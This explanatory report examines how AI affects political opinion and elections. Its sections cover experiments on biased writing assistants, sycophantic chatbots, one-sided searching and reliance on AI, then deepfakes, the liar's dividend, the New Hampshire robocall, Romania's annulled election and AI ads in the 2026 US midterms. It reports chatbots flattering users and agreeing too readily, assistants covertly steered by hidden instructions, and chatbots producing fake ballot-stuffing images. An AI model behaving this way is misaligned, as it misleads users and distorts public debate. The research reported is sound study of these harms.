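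A chatbot's errors are more dangerous than a careless canvasser's because one model may repeat the same mistake to everyone it talks to, while canvassers each make their own. The jury theorem shows how much damage shared errors can do to a majority.

Researchers could directly measure the harm from chatbots' selective use of evidence. They could assign voters to a chatbot that argues one side, to the same chatbot required to state the main objection as well, or to two chatbots that argue opposite sides. A month later, they could test all the voters on facts that favour each side. If voters in the first group knew as much of the opposing evidence as the others, private one-sided persuasion would be less of a threat to deliberation than it appears.

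## Experiments on relying on AI to write, search and judge

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments were told to change people's minds. Most people use AI tools for other purposes, such as drafting a post, looking something up or thinking through a decision. A tool can still influence their opinions if it suggests some arguments more often than others, agrees too readily or leads them to think less for themselves.

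### Writing assistants that lean to one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favorable to social media in one group and critical of it in the other.

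Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's side. Few noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

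The posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas one would expect a convincing argument to work gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related process, in which writers adopt a suggestion's framing and fill it with their own experiences and reasoning, but the study does not establish cause and effect.

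The 2023 experiment covered only one topic, chosen because few people have entrenched views on it, and did not measure participants' opinions beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

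In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who used a biased AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking weeks before the writing task. The opinions of those who used the assistant moved from these baselines towards its position, while the control group's did not.

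The researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but their opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggested text. This suggests that merely seeing the suggestions had an effect, although the people who chose to reject them are not a random group.

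The main doubt is whether these results apply to ordinary tools, because the researchers made their assistants strongly one-sided. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 began to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues had the software repeat the hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. A commercial assistant with a mild lean would probably go along with its user more often. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what an operator could do on purpose than of what happens by accident. The effect may also be smaller for a phone keyboard that suggests single words, since earlier research cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) found that longer suggestions influence opinions more.

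Ordinary AI assistants can also distort a debate by making writers seem more extreme and more confident. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from each writer's rating, notes or draft. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI judged the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100.

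This study measured how writers came across and did not test whether they changed their minds. Even if nobody's opinion changes, readers may conclude that the public is more extreme and more certain than it is. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so did not make them more likely to edit or reject the text. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Choosing the most faithful of several drafts cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to adopt this fix.

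### Assistants that agree with the user

A biased writing assistant pulls all its users in one direction, while a sycophantic one pulls each user further in the direction they already lean. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more. A later version of the paper reached the same conclusion with more than 2,400 participants, a figure reported in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting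 your relationships*.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 participants. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and conversations with disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

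One-sided facts drove the change in opinions, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove the validation, and most of the effect on political opinions would remain.

Both studies compare one kind of chatbot with another, which can mislead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that being challenged may also affect people, so a difference in results between an agreeable and a critical chatbot may come from either one. Its experiments therefore include a neutral chatbot. Researchers also need a group that has no conversation to learn whether people would be better off without one.

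Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group, and their result goes against the worry. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a pool of 30, on matters such as investing, sharing money and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they leaned. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use no chatbot, an ordinary one or one prompted to be more sycophantic.

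The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people detectably further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

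The likely explanation is that even a flattering answer contained points the user had missed. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that unmodified models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' study. The political harm found so far comes from chatbots that researchers told to agree. But most of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied did not involve party loyalty, so their average result may not apply to abortion or guns.

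The findings on what users want also seem to conflict. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Both results can be true if people like agreement better than criticism but get annoyed when a chatbot agrees too much. In that case, companies would have little reason to make their assistants either more or less sycophantic.

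### Questions that invite confirmation

An assistant can also mislead people by choosing true examples that fit what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with a classic puzzle. A chatbot showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule, then gave another example after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

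Suppose 100 sequences fit the true rule and only ten of them also fit the narrower guess. A random example then has a 90% chance of proving the guess wrong. If the chatbot instead picks an example that fits the guess, the person updates her belief by the usual formula:

new odds on her guess = old odds × (chance of this example if her guess is right ÷ chance of it if the true rule is right)

If she assumes the example was random, the ratio is 1/10 divided by 1/100, so her odds rise tenfold. After three examples they have risen a thousandfold, though she has learned nothing about which rule is right. Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to a perfectly rational person whose only mistake is to think the examples were drawn without regard to her guess.

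| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Another group talked to a chatbot that enthusiastically praised their thinking, and 11.8% found the rule. They did no worse than users of the ordinary chatbot, so praise was not the main problem. The size of the contrast with random examples is less certain, because 16% of the people given random examples left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of those given confirming examples. The task was also a low-stakes number puzzle that didn't involve political loyalties.

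People often create the same problem through the questions they ask. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, in which people searched for terms such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". Search engines returned results that matched the wording and reinforced what people already believed. Participants did not recognise that their searches were one-sided. Broader searches made them more willing to update their beliefs, which suggests that a search tool could help by returning results broader than the literal query.

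Talking to an AI system may make people's searches more one-sided. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had people research an essay on a controversial topic using either ordinary web search or a conversational AI system. People asked the AI system more one-sided questions, and a system that shared their opinion increased this bias. Perhaps a full question reveals more of a person's view than a few keywords do. But the paper also cites research suggesting that people avoid opposing views less than the "filter bubble" theory assumes, and that some actively look for them. Because the essay was assigned, the study doesn't show how often voters search this way on their own.

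An assistant that knows a user's politics may give a slanted answer even to a neutral question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in their stated political identity to put the same questions to six AI systems in 7,500 conversations. It concludes that the systems' political biases depend on the user. Two voters could therefore ask an assistant the same question about the identity card and get different answers.

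Disagreement can have the opposite effect. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed them than after talking to either of two other kinds. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) paired people with chatbots that appeared to be on their own political side or the other, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Some participants did not notice the disagreement, possibly because the chatbots stayed respectful. That may be an advantage, because Rathje and colleagues found that people were quick to dismiss a disagreeable chatbot as biased.

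### Handing over the reasoning

Someone who asks AI for an answer may get a good one and learn nothing from it. Researchers have to take the tool away to detect this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI did worse on these and gave up more readily. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests unwillingness to try rather than fear of failing.

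This shows that the assistance did some harm, but not what kind. The control group had just practised the same skill unaided, and the AI group may simply have had less practice, as people who copied from a friend would have. They may also have been annoyed to lose the tool. A single session cannot show that people lose an ability they once had.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested how a biased AI system affects people's judgment. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. Over many rounds, their own judgments also became more biased. The experiment shows that people can pick up an error by repeatedly deferring to it, but they probably have less reason to resist advice about faces than about a political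 party they have supported for years.

Surveys are much weaker evidence than experiments. If heavy users of AI score lower on critical thinking, AI may have weakened it, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Age, education and type of work can also affect both AI use and critical thinking. Such a survey can't separate these explanations, however many people it covers. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn of "cognitive deskilling", but their paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment.

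Some results point the other way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, although this too is only a correlation. The conversations about conspiracy theories in the previous section changed beliefs for at least two months, so people can retain something from an exchange with AI. The outcome probably depends on whether the person works through the reasons or only takes the answer. A political version of the fractions experiment would let voters study several ballot questions with an assistant, then test how well they could explain both sides of a new question without it.

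### How researchers measure sameness

When many people use the same few models, their writing and perhaps their opinions may grow more alike. Researchers can measure this by comparing the words or meanings of texts by different people. Röttger and colleagues also asked readers to rate texts and measured how widely the ratings spread. They used the standard deviation for ratings on a scale and entropy for categories such as a writer's apparent race. Entropy is zero when every answer falls in one category and highest when answers are spread evenly across all categories.

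With AI assistance, the spread narrowed on 22 of 29 measures. The standard deviation of writers' apparent confidence fell from 24.1 points to 20.5, mostly because AI raised the apparent confidence of writers near the bottom of the range by 18.3 points and that of writers near the top by only 2.6. The public therefore looked more confident on average and more uniform, and readers lost a useful sign of who had doubts.

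The change can favour one culture over others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied Indian and American writers. *When Stereotypes GTG* summarises one result of that study, that Indian writers using AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

Similar texts do not prove that people think alike. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is stronger evidence, since people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after they consulted a chatbot. This drop in polarization is good if each person learned something they had overlooked. If they all took the same advice, they would also share its mistakes, which is the danger in the Condorcet example. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing users' wrong answers, as in the test proposed for the jury theorem, but not by measuring the distance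 between the two groups.

Yang and colleagues think that feedback between people and AI is already making ideas more uniform. The experiments described here do not show whether the uniformity lasts after people stop using AI. Röttger and colleagues' participants wrote their own paragraph before they saw the AI version, so the study could not detect a lasting change in how they write. Whether the effect lasts matters for the model of knowledge collapse, in which people gradually stop looking for what the usual answer leaves out. If people's writing became as varied as before within a day of losing the assistant, using it would not have changed how they write on their own.

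### From single users to public debate

The evidence on political judgment is uneven across these effects.

| Effect | Evidence from political questions | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biased writing assistants | Attitudes to the death penalty, voting rights, fracking and other issues | None needed for the main result |
| Sycophancy | Extremity and certainty on four topics, with chatbots told to agree | Personal quarrels, economic decisions |
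| Confirmation-seeking | Research for an essay on a controversial topic | A number puzzle, searches about caffeine |
| Handing over reasoning | None | Fractions, judgments of faces |
| Sameness | How readers see political writers | Descriptions of festivals and food |

In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman worries that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population. If a fifth of voters wrote about the identity card with the same writing assistant, and support among them rose by ten points, as approval of social media did in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, national support would rise by two points. For that to decide a vote, the commonly used assistants would have to lean the same way on the card, people would have to use them for political writing, and the shift would have to last until polling day or be renewed by further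 use. The effects of equally popular assistants that leaned in opposite directions would cancel out, as those of evenly matched campaign chatbots do.

AI help with writing can also affect readers. Röttger and colleagues showed political paragraphs to 7,996 readers and found that AI-assisted ones moved opinions 1.4 points more than the same writers' own versions. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this little. In extreme cases, a tool can reverse the message. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) gives the example of a post calling climate change a hoax, which a small language model rewrote as a call for climate action. An author who didn't check the text would have posted the opposite of their view. The examples were chosen to illustrate such reversals, so they don't show how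 common reversals are.

Sycophancy would work differently, because moving supporters and opponents of the card equally far in opposite directions would leave the vote unchanged. It would harm deliberation by making both groups less willing to reconsider, but only if ordinary assistants had the effect that researchers have so far found with specially instructed ones. The effect on deliberation also depends heavily on what the assistant replaces. A voter who consults one instead of arguing with a neighbour may miss the only serious objection she would have heard, but if she would otherwise have consulted nobody, even a somewhat flattering chatbot may tell her something new.

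## Fabricated media in election campaigns, and the doubt it creates

A fabricated recording influences people by looking like evidence, whereas chatbots and writing assistants influence them through what they argue or suggest. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to show someone doing or saying something they never did. Suppose that two days before a referendum on the identity card, voters receive a recording in which the minister admits that the government will sell their data. If the recording is fake, some may believe it and vote No. If it is real, the minister may call it a deepfake, and some may believe her. Other voters may hear both claims, decide that nobody can tell which is true, and start ignoring all recordings. A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse, so it helps to look at the evidence on each separately.

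### Whether video deceives more than text

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether a deepfake fools more people than a false headline does. More than 5,700 Americans took part. In a mock news feed, some came across a fabricated political scandal, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but about the same share believed the story when it was presented as audio or text.

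Participants also tried to tell real clips from fake ones. Party loyalty had little effect on how well they spotted fakes, but they were much more likely to call a real clip fake if it embarrassed their own side.

A deepfake can still hurt the person it shows. In a 2021 experiment, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed Dutch participants a fabricated clip of a Christian Democrat politician joking about the crucifixion. The clip lowered their opinion of him but not of his party. The study had only 278 participants.

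Both teams used fakes made by 2021, and the technology has improved much since then. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and changed their opinions because of them. Better fakes probably fool more people than the older ones did, but researchers would need to compare them with text again to learn whether they now fool more people than a false headline does.

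### When a politician denies a real recording

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read a response the researchers had written for the politician. In some responses, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents for the story and called on supporters to rally.

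Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than silence or an apology. They worked against written reports of the scandal but were largely ineffective when participants saw it on video. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

A short calculation suggests why video resisted denial, and why it may not continue to. Let f be the share of damaging recordings that are fake, and d the share of politicians caught in a real one who deny it. If everyone shown in a fake denies it, then

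chance that a recording is fake, given a denial = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × d)

Suppose politicians deny every fake recording and half of the real ones. If 2% of damaging recordings are fake, a denial raises the chance that a recording is fake to only about 4%. If 30% are fake, a denial raises it to 46%. When convincing fake videos were rare, denying a real one therefore created little doubt. The Schiff team ran their experiments before anyone could produce a lifelike video by typing a sentence, so their reassuring result for video may not hold today.

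The formula also limits the dividend. If every guilty politician denies, a denial carries no information and the chance stays at 30%. Voters would then have good reason to ignore denials, but they would also have to doubt nearly a third of the recordings they see.

### Warnings, labels and general doubt

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Only a small minority believed that Obama had said it. The full clip ends by revealing the trick, and just over a quarter of those who saw all of it were unsure whether he had said it, compared with just over a third of those who saw a version without the ending. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, though the evidence for this link is weaker because the researchers did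 not randomly assign uncertainty.

Warning people about deepfakes can create the same doubt, even if they never see one. In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help them spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think real ones were fake.

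Whether a warning about fabricated media helps voters depends on its effect on discernment, the gap between how often they believe true material and how often they believe false material. Suppose a warning cuts belief in fakes from 40% to 30% and belief in real clips from 70% to 60%. A researcher who tested only fakes would conclude that the warning worked. But the gap is still 30 points, so voters have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real clips from fakes.

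Labels on individual items have a similar side effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) put the label "AI-generated" on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI model had written them, but the effect was only about a third as large as that of the label "false". The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation ran a comparable test with real and fake videos. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried an AI disclaimer.

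A label can also fail to stop a fake from influencing viewers. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Most participants relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after being warned that the video was fake. So did participants who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task's design may have encouraged this. If the result carries over to campaigns, a disclaimer on a deepfake attack ad would protect the targeted candidate less than lawmakers hope.

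### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer was working for one of Biden's rivals, but said he had acted alone and wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

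The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million and ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the calls cannot have decided it, but it is impossible to tell from Biden's margin how many people stayed at home.

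The call was a lie about voting rather than about a candidate. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* describes similar hypothetical cases, such as a fake video of violence at a polling station or a voice message that warns immigrants of identity checks. A voter who only half believes such a message may still decide it is safer to stay home, whereas half believing a scandal about a candidate need not change anyone's vote.

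### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had reported no campaign spending. Ten days later the president released intelligence documents describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu without saying so, and tens of thousands of cyberattacks on election systems. The documents suggested that a state was behind the operation and likened its methods to Russia's.

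The Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. On 6 December, it annulled the whole election while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round. It cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

The published evidence about Romania's election mostly concerned coordinated accounts and hidden payments, although people often cite the election as one that AI overturned. No deepfake was central to the case. The published documents did not prove that Russia had directed the campaign, and nobody showed how many votes it had moved. The case became less clear when the Romanian news site Snoop reported that a governing party, the National Liberals, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

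Defenders of the annulment could argue that a candidate's hidden, illegally funded campaign had deprived voters of a fair contest, however many votes it affected. Critics included Elena Lasconi, who had qualified to face Georgescu in the second round and said that the state had trampled on democracy. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public has to be able to follow the reasons. It did not rule on the Romanian decision itself.

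That advice addresses the problem that matters most for shared facts, which is that Romanians who doubted the court could not check the intelligence themselves. Officials later barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. The loser, George Simion, conceded and then asked the court to annul that election too, also alleging foreign interference. The court refused. Losing candidates can thus learn from an annulment to make the same claim, but Romania still had a procedure that settled the matter.

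### What reviewers found after 2024

More people voted in national elections in 2024 than in any earlier year, and many commentators had expected deepfakes to disrupt those elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no evidence that such material measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, but concluded that AI fakes amplified other disinformation and inflamed the debate.

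In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, which *Wired* had collected. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, such as campaigns' use of AI to translate speeches. They argued that content similar to the deceptive cases would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

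Each count includes only the fakes that somebody noticed. Fact-checkers rarely see private messages, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. But fakes were a small part of the false material in circulation when measured by three quite different methods, so fakes are unlikely to have decided a national election.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI-generated advertising had become routine. The most detailed count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its staff search for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow press reports and look for signs of AI in the ads they already monitor, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They cover broadcast television, internet-connected television and online ads. AdImpact, a company that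 tracks political ads, estimates the spending.

| Running total | AI ads | Estimated spending | Republican or pro-Republican share | Ads with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% of ads | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 27% |
| After the vote | Not reported | At least $187 million | Over 90% of spending | Not reported |

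The May shares come from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the October count and says the project found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. Democratic sponsors paid for 12% of the October ads, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

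Two accounts of the final total differ slightly on the Republican share. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, while *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (KPBS, 2026), an NPR report, states that more than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. The second account fits the earlier counts better, since the Republican share was higher for spending than for ads in both September and October.

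Nobody has established why Republicans used AI so much more. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept such ads because party leaders had supported the AI industry. He and his fellow directors suggested in Salon that Democrats generally favour tighter rules for campaigns, but acknowledged that they were speculating. The method may also exaggerate the gap. Retouched backgrounds don't attract press coverage the way deepfakes of opponents do, so the count would miss more of a party's AI use if that party mainly retouched.

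State laws did little to produce disclaimers. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's summary, counted more than 30 states with some rule on AI in political advertising by June, most commonly a disclaimer requirement, and no federal rule. The Wesleyan directors found disclaimers on 29% of AI ads in states with such laws and 32% in states without, so voters could not assume that an ad without a disclaimer was free of AI. The comparison does not show that campaigns broke the law, because some of those laws cover only deepfakes of candidates and at least one took effect after an ad in the comparison had aired.

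### Why the spending total does not measure deception

Two accurate counts of AI advertising can differ severalfold, depending on their dates and, just as much, on what they include. The Wesleyan Media Project's total grew more than ninefold between May and the vote. In September, counting only ads with disclaimers would have given about 50 ads and less than $18 million, instead of 164 ads and nearly $80 million. Counting only realistic deepfakes would leave out ads that used AI to draw a crowd or replace stock footage of a handshake. The project includes all of these and still considers its figure an undercount, because nobody can reliably detect every use of AI.

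Most of these differences also affect how much an ad could deceive. An ad for Mike Rogers, a Republican in Michigan, showed his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding inside a Trojan horse with three well-known allies. Few viewers can have mistaken it for news footage. In Texas, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee made a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, reciting posts he had written years earlier and adding "So true. So true," which he had not said. An ad for Mike Collins, a Republican in Georgia, had Senator Jon Ossoff say that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. The words were invented but not absurd enough to reveal that the clip was fake.

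An ad can also mislead people who know that AI made it. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad that showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. Viewers could see that the scene was staged and still come away with a false idea of his religious views. A fact-checker has to separate the fabricated scene from the claim it is meant to support. Only the AI-generated scene is new, because campaigns have always been able to caricature an opponent's beliefs with an actor or a cartoon.

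Spending is also a poor measure of reach. The political committee behind a fabricated scene of El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America" had reported only $92,000 of spending against him, but news agencies described the ad around the world. Kramer's fake Biden recording cost $150 to make. A campaign can spend millions to broadcast an ad in which AI only improved the lighting.

### Whether the ads changed votes

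KPBS reported in a headline that the ads did not sway voters. It based this on the opinions of strategists and a few voters, and on the losses of many Republicans the ads supported. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the ads were often too absurd to persuade. Before the vote, other strategists had told Reuters that AI ads appeared effective. Neither group had compared voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

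The losses are weak evidence too, because Republican candidates bought nearly all the AI advertising. In an unpopular year for the party, AI ads would look useless even if each had won a few votes. Paxton's campaign could be cited as a success or a failure. He used AI ads heavily and won his primary against Senator John Cornyn, who also used them, but then lost to Talarico.

Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University was more cautious in The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, an AFP report from September. He thought AI ads might help raise funds and mobilise supporters, but saw little evidence that they influenced how people vote. He said they might also backfire on candidates who ran them as the public turned against AI. Talarico evidently saw an advantage in that shift in opinion, since his own ads ended with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

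### Crowd-sourced notes and content provenance

Meta and X have dropped professional fact-checking in favour of notes written by users. On X, a note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past rate it as helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and estimated how the posts that received public notes would have spread without them. Once a note appeared, it reduced later reposts and likes by more than 40%. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most of the spread came before the note.

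The need for agreement makes notes more credible but delays or blocks them on the most divisive subjects. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had written accurate notes. X had not shown the notes to all users on 74% of the posts. A false recording released two days before a referendum could mislead voters before the two sides agreed on a correction.

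Content provenance takes the opposite approach and certifies real material. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and software can check the signature to detect later tampering. This works well against the liar's dividend, because a journalist with a signed recording of the minister could show that it was genuine. It helps much less against fakes, because most genuine files also lack a record, so a missing one doesn't prove that a file is fake.

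K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain responded to provenance records on social media posts. The records often made people doubt deceptive images, as intended. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest images. Platforms often strip the records when users upload files. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube indicated that it was not real, in a description that viewers had to open.

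Chatbots may not help voters identify fabricated media either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also did not refuse requests for images of election workers stuffing ballot boxes.

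### Doubt that an election result cannot reveal

A fake would have to change many votes before anyone could see its effect in an election result. If it reached 5% of voters and switched one in fifty of them from one side to the other, the gap between the sides would move by 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would not detect it.

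The effect of doubt is even harder to detect in an election result. If supporters and opponents of the identity card both stopped trusting recordings, the vote might come out the same. The harm would appear later, when a genuine recording showed the minister lying about a data leak and neither side took it seriously. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP that this loss of trust worried her more than voters believing the ads. Ridout also fears that voters will decide to believe nothing.

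There is little evidence so far that this has happened outside experiments. KPBS cites a survey in which about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The survey measures worry, which news coverage of deepfakes could produce on its own, and does not show whether those people now reject authentic footage. The Schiff team found that false denials left trust in the media intact, which is a reason not to assume that they do. To find out, researchers would need to show the same voters authentic and fabricated clips before and after a campaign and see whether belief in the authentic ones had fallen.

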